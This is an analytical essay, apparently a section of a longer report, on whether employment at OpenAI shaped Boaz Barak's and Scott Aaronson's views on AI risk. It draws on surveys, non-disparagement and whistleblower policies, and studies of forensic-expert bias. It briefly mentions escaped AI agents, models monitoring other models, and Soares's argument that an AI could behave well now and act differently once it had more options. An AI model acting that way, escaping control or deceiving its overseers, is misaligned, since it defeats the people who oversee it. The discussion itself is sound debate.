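| Barak, January 2025: people can survive a hostile AI if defenders have enough computing power | November 2022 and 2023: well-equipped people can match a rogue AI, and computation measures intelligence | Close, though he had not yet combined the two ideas |
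| Barak, January 2025: markets will adapt too slowly to make AI safe | April 2023: a company's incentives can favour safety or oppose it | Partial |
| Barak, 2026: AI may be speeding up its own development | April 2023: if AI made it cheaper to build better AI, costs could fall radically | Partial, because he did not claim that this was happening |
| Barak, 2026: models can monitor other models | April 2023: checking work is easier than creating it | Partial |

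Barak's view of computing power is the best evidence that labs drew theorists who already held these views. In *Thoughts on AI safety*, he argued that intelligence belongs more to a whole system than to any one member. He noted that human brains have not grown for a hundred thousand years, but human society has become far more capable, and everyone can draw on its knowledge. He expected the same of AI, so that progress would lift "all (good and bad) boats".

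On this view, the outcome of a fight with a hostile AI depends on how many copies of the same models each side can run. Barak had also proposed measuring a model's intelligence by the computation used to train it. He published both ideas before he joined OpenAI. The rule he published in 2025, that defenders need some finite multiple of the attackers' computing power, added little to them, and he could easily have reached it at Harvard.

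Some of the partial matches are weaker evidence. *Thoughts on AI safety* lists such a broad range of dangers that almost anything Barak worried about later would match one of them. For example, in 2023 it mentioned concentration of power only in passing, as one of several social harms in a single item, but by July 2026 this was one of his main concerns. The earlier mention doesn't explain why it became a higher priority for him.

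Selection can't explain these positions, which appear only after the men took their posts:

- Barak's forecast that AI would reach "AGI level" in two to four years, when he had earlier spoken of decades.
- Barak's idea of bounded misalignment and his use of it to argue that models make trustworthy monitors.
- Barak's decision to stop ranking malicious people above every other danger.
- Barak's view that a verified pause should be among the options.
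- Aaronson's conclusion, after OpenAI's board fired Altman, that only dramatic evidence would slow AI development.
- Aaronson's statement in 2026 that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes.

Selective hiring can explain why theorists at labs hold different views from theorists elsewhere, but it can't by itself explain why one theorist contradicts what he wrote three years earlier. However, a lab might hire people whose views are already changing. Suppose a theorist's forecast for when very capable AI will arrive moves from 2070 to 2050 in the two years before she joins a lab, then to 2035 in the two years after. The job may have had nothing to do with the later change, because she was already revising her forecast quickly when she was hired.

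Aaronson resembled this theorist in June 2022. He had recently stopped treating superintelligence as a distant curiosity and come to think it was prudent to worry about it, and he praised scientists who "update and adapt" when reality surprises them. It is unsurprising that he changed his mind again when AI began solving famous problems. Barak's shorter forecast might have a similar explanation, but showing that he was already moving in that direction would require a dated forecast from late 2023.

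### The range of opinion outside

Whether OpenAI picked unusual theorists depends on what other researchers think. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked some of them for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

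The median answer was similar across four versions of the question, at 5 percent in three and 10 percent in the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. But the respondents had also selected themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* puts the number of invitations at about 20,000, so roughly one researcher in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought they took the existential danger for granted. If many sceptics did the same, the true median is lower. Some alarmed researchers may have ignored the invitation too, so the size of the error is hard to guess.

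In a later survey, researchers described their concerns in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on thousands of these answers and reports that existential risk was the main worry of only 3 percent of researchers and did not rank among the top ten concerns. This doesn't contradict the 2023 figures, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about something she considers nearly certain, such as job losses.

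An event at Harvard shows how an audience can select itself. Before the speakers had a chance to persuade anyone, the organisers asked attendees a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and the average answer was 50.5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap from the survey result partly to who chose to come, along with differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress.

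Familiarity with AI safety may also affect selection. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about safety may make people worry, or worried people may read more about it. Either way, a lab hiring for an alignment team will meet candidates who are more concerned than those it would meet when hiring people to make models faster.

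None of these figures separates researchers in companies from researchers in universities, the comparison that matters most here. In November 2022, Aaronson thought the Reform branch already included a large fraction of safety researchers in both places. If he was right, labs could find moderates without any special effort. A gap between industry and academia in a single survey couldn't settle the question either, because selection and pressure from employers would each produce one. Researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they changed jobs.

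Aaronson's half-joking estimate of 2 percent was below the median in the 2023 survey, so he was not especially worried by that standard. But his critics understood the estimate to cover only extinction, a narrower event than the one in the survey. The survey also covered AI researchers in general, and complexity theorists may think differently.

Finding two moderates at a lab is also weak evidence of sorting. In the invented field, two theorists picked at random would both be moderates 25 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent for two picked from the recruits. Two moderates are therefore about three times as likely with that much sorting as with none. Even this ratio overstates the evidence, because Aaronson and Barak are old friends who may have influenced each other.

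### Views that change before the contract

A person can start adjusting their opinions while considering a job. They meet their future colleagues, want to like them and look for reasons to accept. If so, an essay written just before they were hired already reflects the employer's influence, and a reader who uses it as a baseline will mistake that influence for a view the person already held.

Aaronson's June 2022 post is hard to use as evidence of what he believed before OpenAI could influence him, because he wrote it after long conversations with the company's staff. In an update dated June 18, he admitted that he had kept AI safety at a distance until he could point to systems like GPT-3 to justify it to critics. He thought he had principled reasons, since few research programmes succeed for decades against the opposition of mainstream science, but he acknowledged that "self-serving bias"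 might have played a part. If respectability affected when he took the subject seriously, an offer from a leading AI company could have affected it too.

His reply to the readers who asked about a hypothetical job is better evidence of his earlier views, because he wrote it before Leike contacted him. It shows what would attract him to alignment work, but not how dangerous he thought AI was. The 2008 post discusses the danger, but it is too old to show when his view changed.

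The evidence is better for Barak. He and Edelman published their essay about three months before he spoke at OpenAI's workshop, and he wrote *Thoughts on AI safety* about two months after it. If contact with the company was changing his mind, the second essay should differ noticeably from the first. It is a little more relaxed about misuse, but it makes many of the same arguments, including that powerful AI will be available to defenders as well as attackers. His interest in the subject predates both essays. An earlier post on Windows on Theory, the blog where he publishes his essays, discusses whether larger models would lead to AGI.

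Barak had already written a paper with Sutskever by then, so OpenAI's people could have influenced him even earlier. But academics collaborate widely, and a joint paper in 2020 is a much weaker tie than a job offer. The selection explanation therefore fits Barak's doubts about takeover fairly well. It is weaker for Aaronson, whose largest change before joining OpenAI happened at some point in the 14 years between his 2008 post and the week he announced the job.

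## The case that employment shaped what they believed or said

Selective hiring can't explain a view that a theorist adopted after joining a lab, but *affiliation pressure* might. The term covers every influence an employer has on what people believe or say. Some of it affects only speech, as when a theorist keeps quiet because of a contract, a confidentiality rule, valuable shares or a manager who reads drafts. It can also affect belief, because people feel loyal to their colleagues and want to think that their work does good.

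A blog post reads the same whether working at a lab changed the theorist's beliefs or only what he was willing to say. What he says after leaving may show which happened, because he can then describe any fears he hid to protect his job. If he instead came to find those fears silly, he will probably go on saying so.

### The price of leaving

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for life. According to a report by the news site Vox, quoted by Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

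Some former employees had seven days to sign, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances* (2024). OpenAI resisted when at least two asked for more time, and it told one that not signing "could impact your equity". An April 2023 company document signed by Altman gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to take equity back from former employees or stop them from selling it. Altman said he hadn't known what was happening but should have, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to staff for the wording, which had been standard since 2019.

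On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the ban from its exit papers and released most of the people who had already agreed to it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes an exception for agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee, so a few former employees may still be unable to speak freely.

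These agreements explain little about what Aaronson and Barak wrote. Barak has never left OpenAI, and Aaronson's leave ended after the company had dropped the ban. A clause can't influence what people write before they discover it on their way out. But the agreements may have distorted the public debate if alarmed employees left between 2019 and 2024 and signed, because outsiders would have heard less from them than from contented colleagues who stayed.

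### What employees can say now

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026) allows employees to take safety concerns to any government body with authority to receive them, including Congress and California's attorney general, without first telling the company. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against employees who act in good faith. Employees can also report a concern anonymously inside OpenAI, where the compliance team may pass it to senior leaders or the board's safety committee.

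*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. Earlier contracts had drawn complaints. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* quotes one employee who thought they signaled that OpenAI didn't want its staff talking to federal regulators. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. Its current rules aren't purely voluntary, since California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also require protection for whistleblowers, as Drew points out in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

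The same policy treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, including journalists, as misconduct, though European law may protect public disclosure in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public. The policy doesn't forbid opinions about AI risk. A theorist at OpenAI can write that he expects an AI takeover, but he can't publish the confidential test result that convinced him.

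Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), said that Californian law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report a problem inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He didn't judge whether OpenAI had acted rightly, because he didn't know what the three had shared.

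The researchers replied in a public letter a week later. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that they feared the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denied this and said a thorough investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

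Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Either way, OpenAI's other researchers now know they can be fired for sharing the wrong thing with a safety group, and some will probably share less than the rules allow.

Barak described a very different atmosphere shortly before the firings. In a LessWrong comment written no later than mid-September, he said that at OpenAI "it does not feel at all that safety or alignment people are disempowered". He thought people in every team had heard the recent warning shots "loud and clear". He advised safety researchers who felt their work made no difference to look elsewhere, and he did not claim that a lab was the best workplace for every safety researcher.

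I see no reason to doubt that OpenAI felt this way to Barak. But he has a Harvard chair to return to, and the chief executive reads his drafts. A junior researcher whose income and visa depend on the job might feel less powerful there.

### Experts who thought they knew their client

Some of the best evidence that an employer can change an expert's judgement comes from criminal justice. American prosecutors and defence lawyers hire psychologists to assess how dangerous an offender is, and the prosecution's experts tend to report higher risk than the defence's. This could be because lawyers choose experts who usually give the answer they want.

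Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) removed that possibility in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* by randomly assigning experts to a side. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* has the fullest description of their method. The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two risk assessment tools if they agreed to return and score offenders' files for $100 each. The training drew 118 people from 15 states, and 108 came back three weeks later.

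Each expert then spent about 15 minutes with a retired lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. There was no case, and everyone scored the same three old files, with the names removed. Some also scored a fourth. Only four people guessed that they were in an experiment, and the researchers discarded their data.

One of the tools, the PCL-R, measures psychopathic traits on a 40-point scale and requires a lot of judgement, for example about whether someone is "glib". On the three main files, experts who believed they worked for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who believed they worked for the defence. The researchers also paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as a trial might. In 29 percent of the pairs, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points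 higher. Boccaccini said ordinary disagreement would produce such a gap in fewer than 3 percent of pairs.

The researchers reported the difference as an effect size,

$$d = \frac{\text{prosecution average} - \text{defence average}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

which reached 0.85 at its largest. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a $d$ of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert will give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time. With no bias, it would be 50 percent.

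The other tool, the Static-99R, is more structured and leaves less room for judgement. Its scores differed in the same direction but by less, and *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie also stressed that not every expert was biased.

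The experts were bad at recognizing this bias in themselves. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to it, people in public jobs named private practitioners, and older experts and newcomers named each other. Barak did better when he called himself "obviously biased", but people can know they are biased without knowing how much or on which questions.

Later experiments have found weaker or less consistent effects. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave a summary of a child abuse case to 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess a witness's credibility. They told each participant that they had been hired by the defence, the victim's side or the court. The three groups rated the child's statement about equally credible, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence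 against it than those working for the victim's side. A structured method of comparing hypotheses didn't remove this difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier study in which letters from the two sides produced no bias.

Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose work they would accept in death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly on average than the 140 who would work for anyone. Another 42 refused all such work. Experts can therefore choose the side they already agree with and then lean further towards it once they are hired. Barak's doubts about takeover could likewise come both from views he already held and from his employment.

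### From a score sheet to an essay

The court experiments suggest several reasons to expect more bias in a theorist's blog than in a psychologist's score. An essay on AI risk leaves much more room for judgement than the PCL-R, which has a list of items and a scoring manual. The psychologists met their supposed client for 15 minutes and earned about $400, whereas Barak has worked at OpenAI for nearly three years. The German result may be the most relevant, because an essayist decides which evidence to discuss and can mislead readers without stating anything he doesn't believe.

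There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect on Barak than on the psychologists. The psychologists had never seen these offenders before, so they had no earlier opinion to defend. Barak had published an essay explaining his doubts about AI takeover a year before he joined OpenAI, and critics who remember it would notice if he changed his position without giving a reason. He also writes under his own name, and people like Christiano and Kokotajlo argue with him in public, while nobody argued with the psychologists.

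The psychologists also knew what their client wanted, since a prosecutor hopes for a high risk score. It is much less clear what OpenAI would like a theorist to say about AI takeover. Reassurance might help it avoid strict laws, while alarm might make its products look powerful. The experiment shows that honest experts can drift towards the side that pays them, so we shouldn't assume that theorists are immune. But we can't tell from it how far Barak drifted, and we can use it to predict the direction of drift only on questions where OpenAI has a clear preference.

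### What Altman read and praised

Altman, the researcher Alec Radford and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba commented on Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* before Barak published it in January 2025. Barak thanked all three at the end of the essay and added that they didn't necessarily endorse it. At the beginning, he wrote that the opinions were his own and not his employer's.

This arrangement could put pressure on an author even if nobody asks him to change anything, because he knows who will read the draft. But Barak disclosed it, and he disagreed with one of his reviewers, Zaremba, in the essay itself. Zaremba wanted AI to comply with its rules "lovingly", with a bias towards human welfare, so that it wouldn't blindly help a user to harm himself. Barak thought the word was probably unnecessary, since reasonable people already have basic empathy. A reader would need the earlier drafts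 to tell whether Altman's comments made any difference.

In the spring of 2026, Altman publicly called *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* "a very good post". Zvi, who collected the reactions in his newsletter *AI #162*, had major objections to two of the four graphs, but he was pleased that the head of OpenAI had endorsed a post saying that alignment wasn't improving fast enough and society wasn't ready.

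Soares, who works at MIRI, was harsher. He wrote that safety staff at AI companies "apparently can't tell the difference" between an AI that superficially does what people ask and one with the deeper properties a safe superintelligence would need. He thought Barak's graph of alignment measured the wrong thing, because methods that work on today's models might have only a shallow effect and fail on much smarter ones.

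When Barak asked, Soares agreed that current models mostly do what people ask, understand people's intentions fairly well, and have improved over time. Barak suggested that Soares must expect a sudden break in the trend, but Soares said he didn't. He compared AI training to human evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and for a long time they mostly did. They never began to plot against evolution, but once they were clever enough, they invented birth control. Soares said an AI might similarly behave well today because of drives that would make it act differently once it had more options.

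Soares's objection is good, but it doesn't show that working at OpenAI caused Barak's mistake, if it is one. Christiano made related objections in 2022, when Barak was still at Harvard. Soares also has an affiliation, since his institute has argued for years that superintelligence would be lethal.

A shorter reply in the same discussion is more relevant to affiliation pressure. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, welcomed Altman's endorsement but said that the actions of OpenAI's public affairs team and related political groups didn't seem consistent with taking Barak's concerns seriously. Barak's post had blamed "our governments and institutions" for failing to prepare and had not mentioned lobbying by AI companies. Raising that subject would have meant criticising his colleagues at OpenAI, a problem an independent professor would not have had. The omission fits the kind of bias Otzipka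 and Volbert found, in which people choose different evidence without changing their overall verdict. However, one omission from a four-paragraph post is weak evidence, and Barak may have been thinking about other things.

### Obedience and the Model Spec

Barak's writing matches OpenAI's interests most closely in his preference, from January 2025, for AI that complies with a written specification. OpenAI was already training its models to follow one. Its main rival, Anthropic, put more weight on giving a model good character. Tom Reed, quoted in Zvi's newsletter in the spring of 2026, said that OpenAI wanted models to follow instructions within fixed bounds and have no other objectives, while Anthropic wanted to create a virtuous being.

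On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec now lists five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation for the others. Barak had published *Machines of Faithful Obedience* 16 months earlier.

The resemblance might mean that Barak absorbed his employer's philosophy. He might equally have influenced it, because his job includes working out how models should follow instructions, and his essay came out long before the revision. Barak and OpenAI could also have learned from the same failures in training. The dates don't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, after Barak joined but before he wrote about compliance.

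The match isn't exact, either. In his 2025 essay, Barak defended long, detailed rules and compared them to the hundreds of thousands of pages of American law. The October revision removed much of the detailed guidance on style and relied more on models' judgement. That is closer to Barak's view by the summer of 2026, when he was giving more weight to good values. He and the company seem to have moved in the same direction at about the same time.

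Barak had reasons for his view that have nothing to do with selling AI. In 2020, during the pandemic, more than 1,000 American health workers signed a letter that supported protests against racism but not protests against stay-at-home orders. He thought the signers had damaged public trust by putting their idea of the greater good ahead of their professional rules, and he didn't want AI to do the same. He had also complained in 2022 that safety researchers paid too much attention to giving AI the right values.

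Even so, I would most suspect affiliation pressure here. Barak first set out the view in detail after he joined OpenAI, it supports his employer's approach over a competitor's, and customers generally want products that follow instructions. In a LessWrong comment, he defined a model's intended behaviour to include the wishes of everyone authorised to instruct it, not just the user's. By that definition, a model that refuses a user's request because OpenAI's rules forbid it is still fully obedient. This is a sensible way to run a commercial service, but it also gives the most authority to the company that writes the rules.

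### Do the changes help OpenAI?

If employment shaped what Barak wrote, his views should have moved in directions that suit OpenAI more often than not.

| What Barak added or changed | How it could help OpenAI | How it could hurt OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| He expects "AGI level" abilities within two to four years | Investors and customers may expect more from its products | Governments may decide they need strict laws quickly |
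| AI should comply with a written specification | It supports OpenAI's approach over Anthropic's | OpenAI has to answer for what the specification permits |
| A fixed, high share of computing power should go to safety | OpenAI looks responsible if it agrees | Less computing power is left for products and research |
| Current failures mostly stay close to the assigned task | Companies can use models widely and let them monitor one another | Critics can test the claim against incidents such as the Hugging Face attack |
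| Alignment is improving too slowly and society isn't ready | Governments take much of the blame | It is an argument for slowing down |
| A verified pause should be among the options | A pause might protect the leading companies from new competitors | OpenAI would have to stop some of its most valuable work |

Most of the rows can be read as evidence for or against a commercial motive. Barak's shorter timeline would please an investor and worry a regulator. His warning that society isn't ready undermines the case for releasing better models quickly, yet Altman praised the post that contained it. Looking for a commercial motive is a poor test, because someone determined to find one could find it in every row and in almost anything else Barak might have written.

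It is still useful for comparing the rows. Following his proposal to reserve a high share of computing power for safety would cost OpenAI a great deal, and he made it in the essay that Altman had read in draft. This is decent evidence that he could publish inconvenient opinions. His claims about compliance and about failures that stay close to the task are more convenient, because they suggest that OpenAI's methods basically work and that the remaining problems need more effort rather than a halt. Those two claims may still be true, but readers should ask for better evidence for them than for the others.

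In his warning, Pachocki said more alarming things than Barak did and kept his job as OpenAI's chief scientist. If Barak privately agreed with Pachocki, fear of being fired probably did not keep him from saying so. This makes pressure on his speech a less likely explanation than pressure on his beliefs, although a chief scientist may have more freedom than other employees.

### Did Aaronson change after he left?

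Of the two, only Aaronson's statements can show whether anything changed when the job ended. If OpenAI had been limiting what he said, his statements should have changed soon after the summer of 2024.

One early sign is his post supporting SB 1047, which came out that September, a month after OpenAI had opposed the bill. While at OpenAI in 2023, he had said that he would favour much tougher restrictions once AI was clearly hurting people, and the bill would have imposed duties on developers before that point. He may have felt freer to contradict the company once he had left it. But he had wanted some regulation all along, so supporting a particular bill was only a small change.

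The large change in his views came two years later. The escaped agents and AI-written proofs of 2026 explain that delay much better than a release from pressure does.

However, the lack of a sudden change in 2024 could mean either that OpenAI put little pressure on Aaronson or that it changed his beliefs in ways that lasted after he left. He had made friends there and was open to consulting for AI organisations in future. His public statements don't show which explanation is right.

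Leaving a lab doesn't make someone fully independent either. Aaronson's neutrality depends partly on who funds the alignment research he now does at Austin. Many of the philanthropists who fund such work fear losing control of AI, so their grants could push a professor towards alarm, much as a lab's salary could push him towards reassurance. He also relies on well-placed sources for news of the labs' unpublished results, and they might tell him less if he wrote things they disliked.
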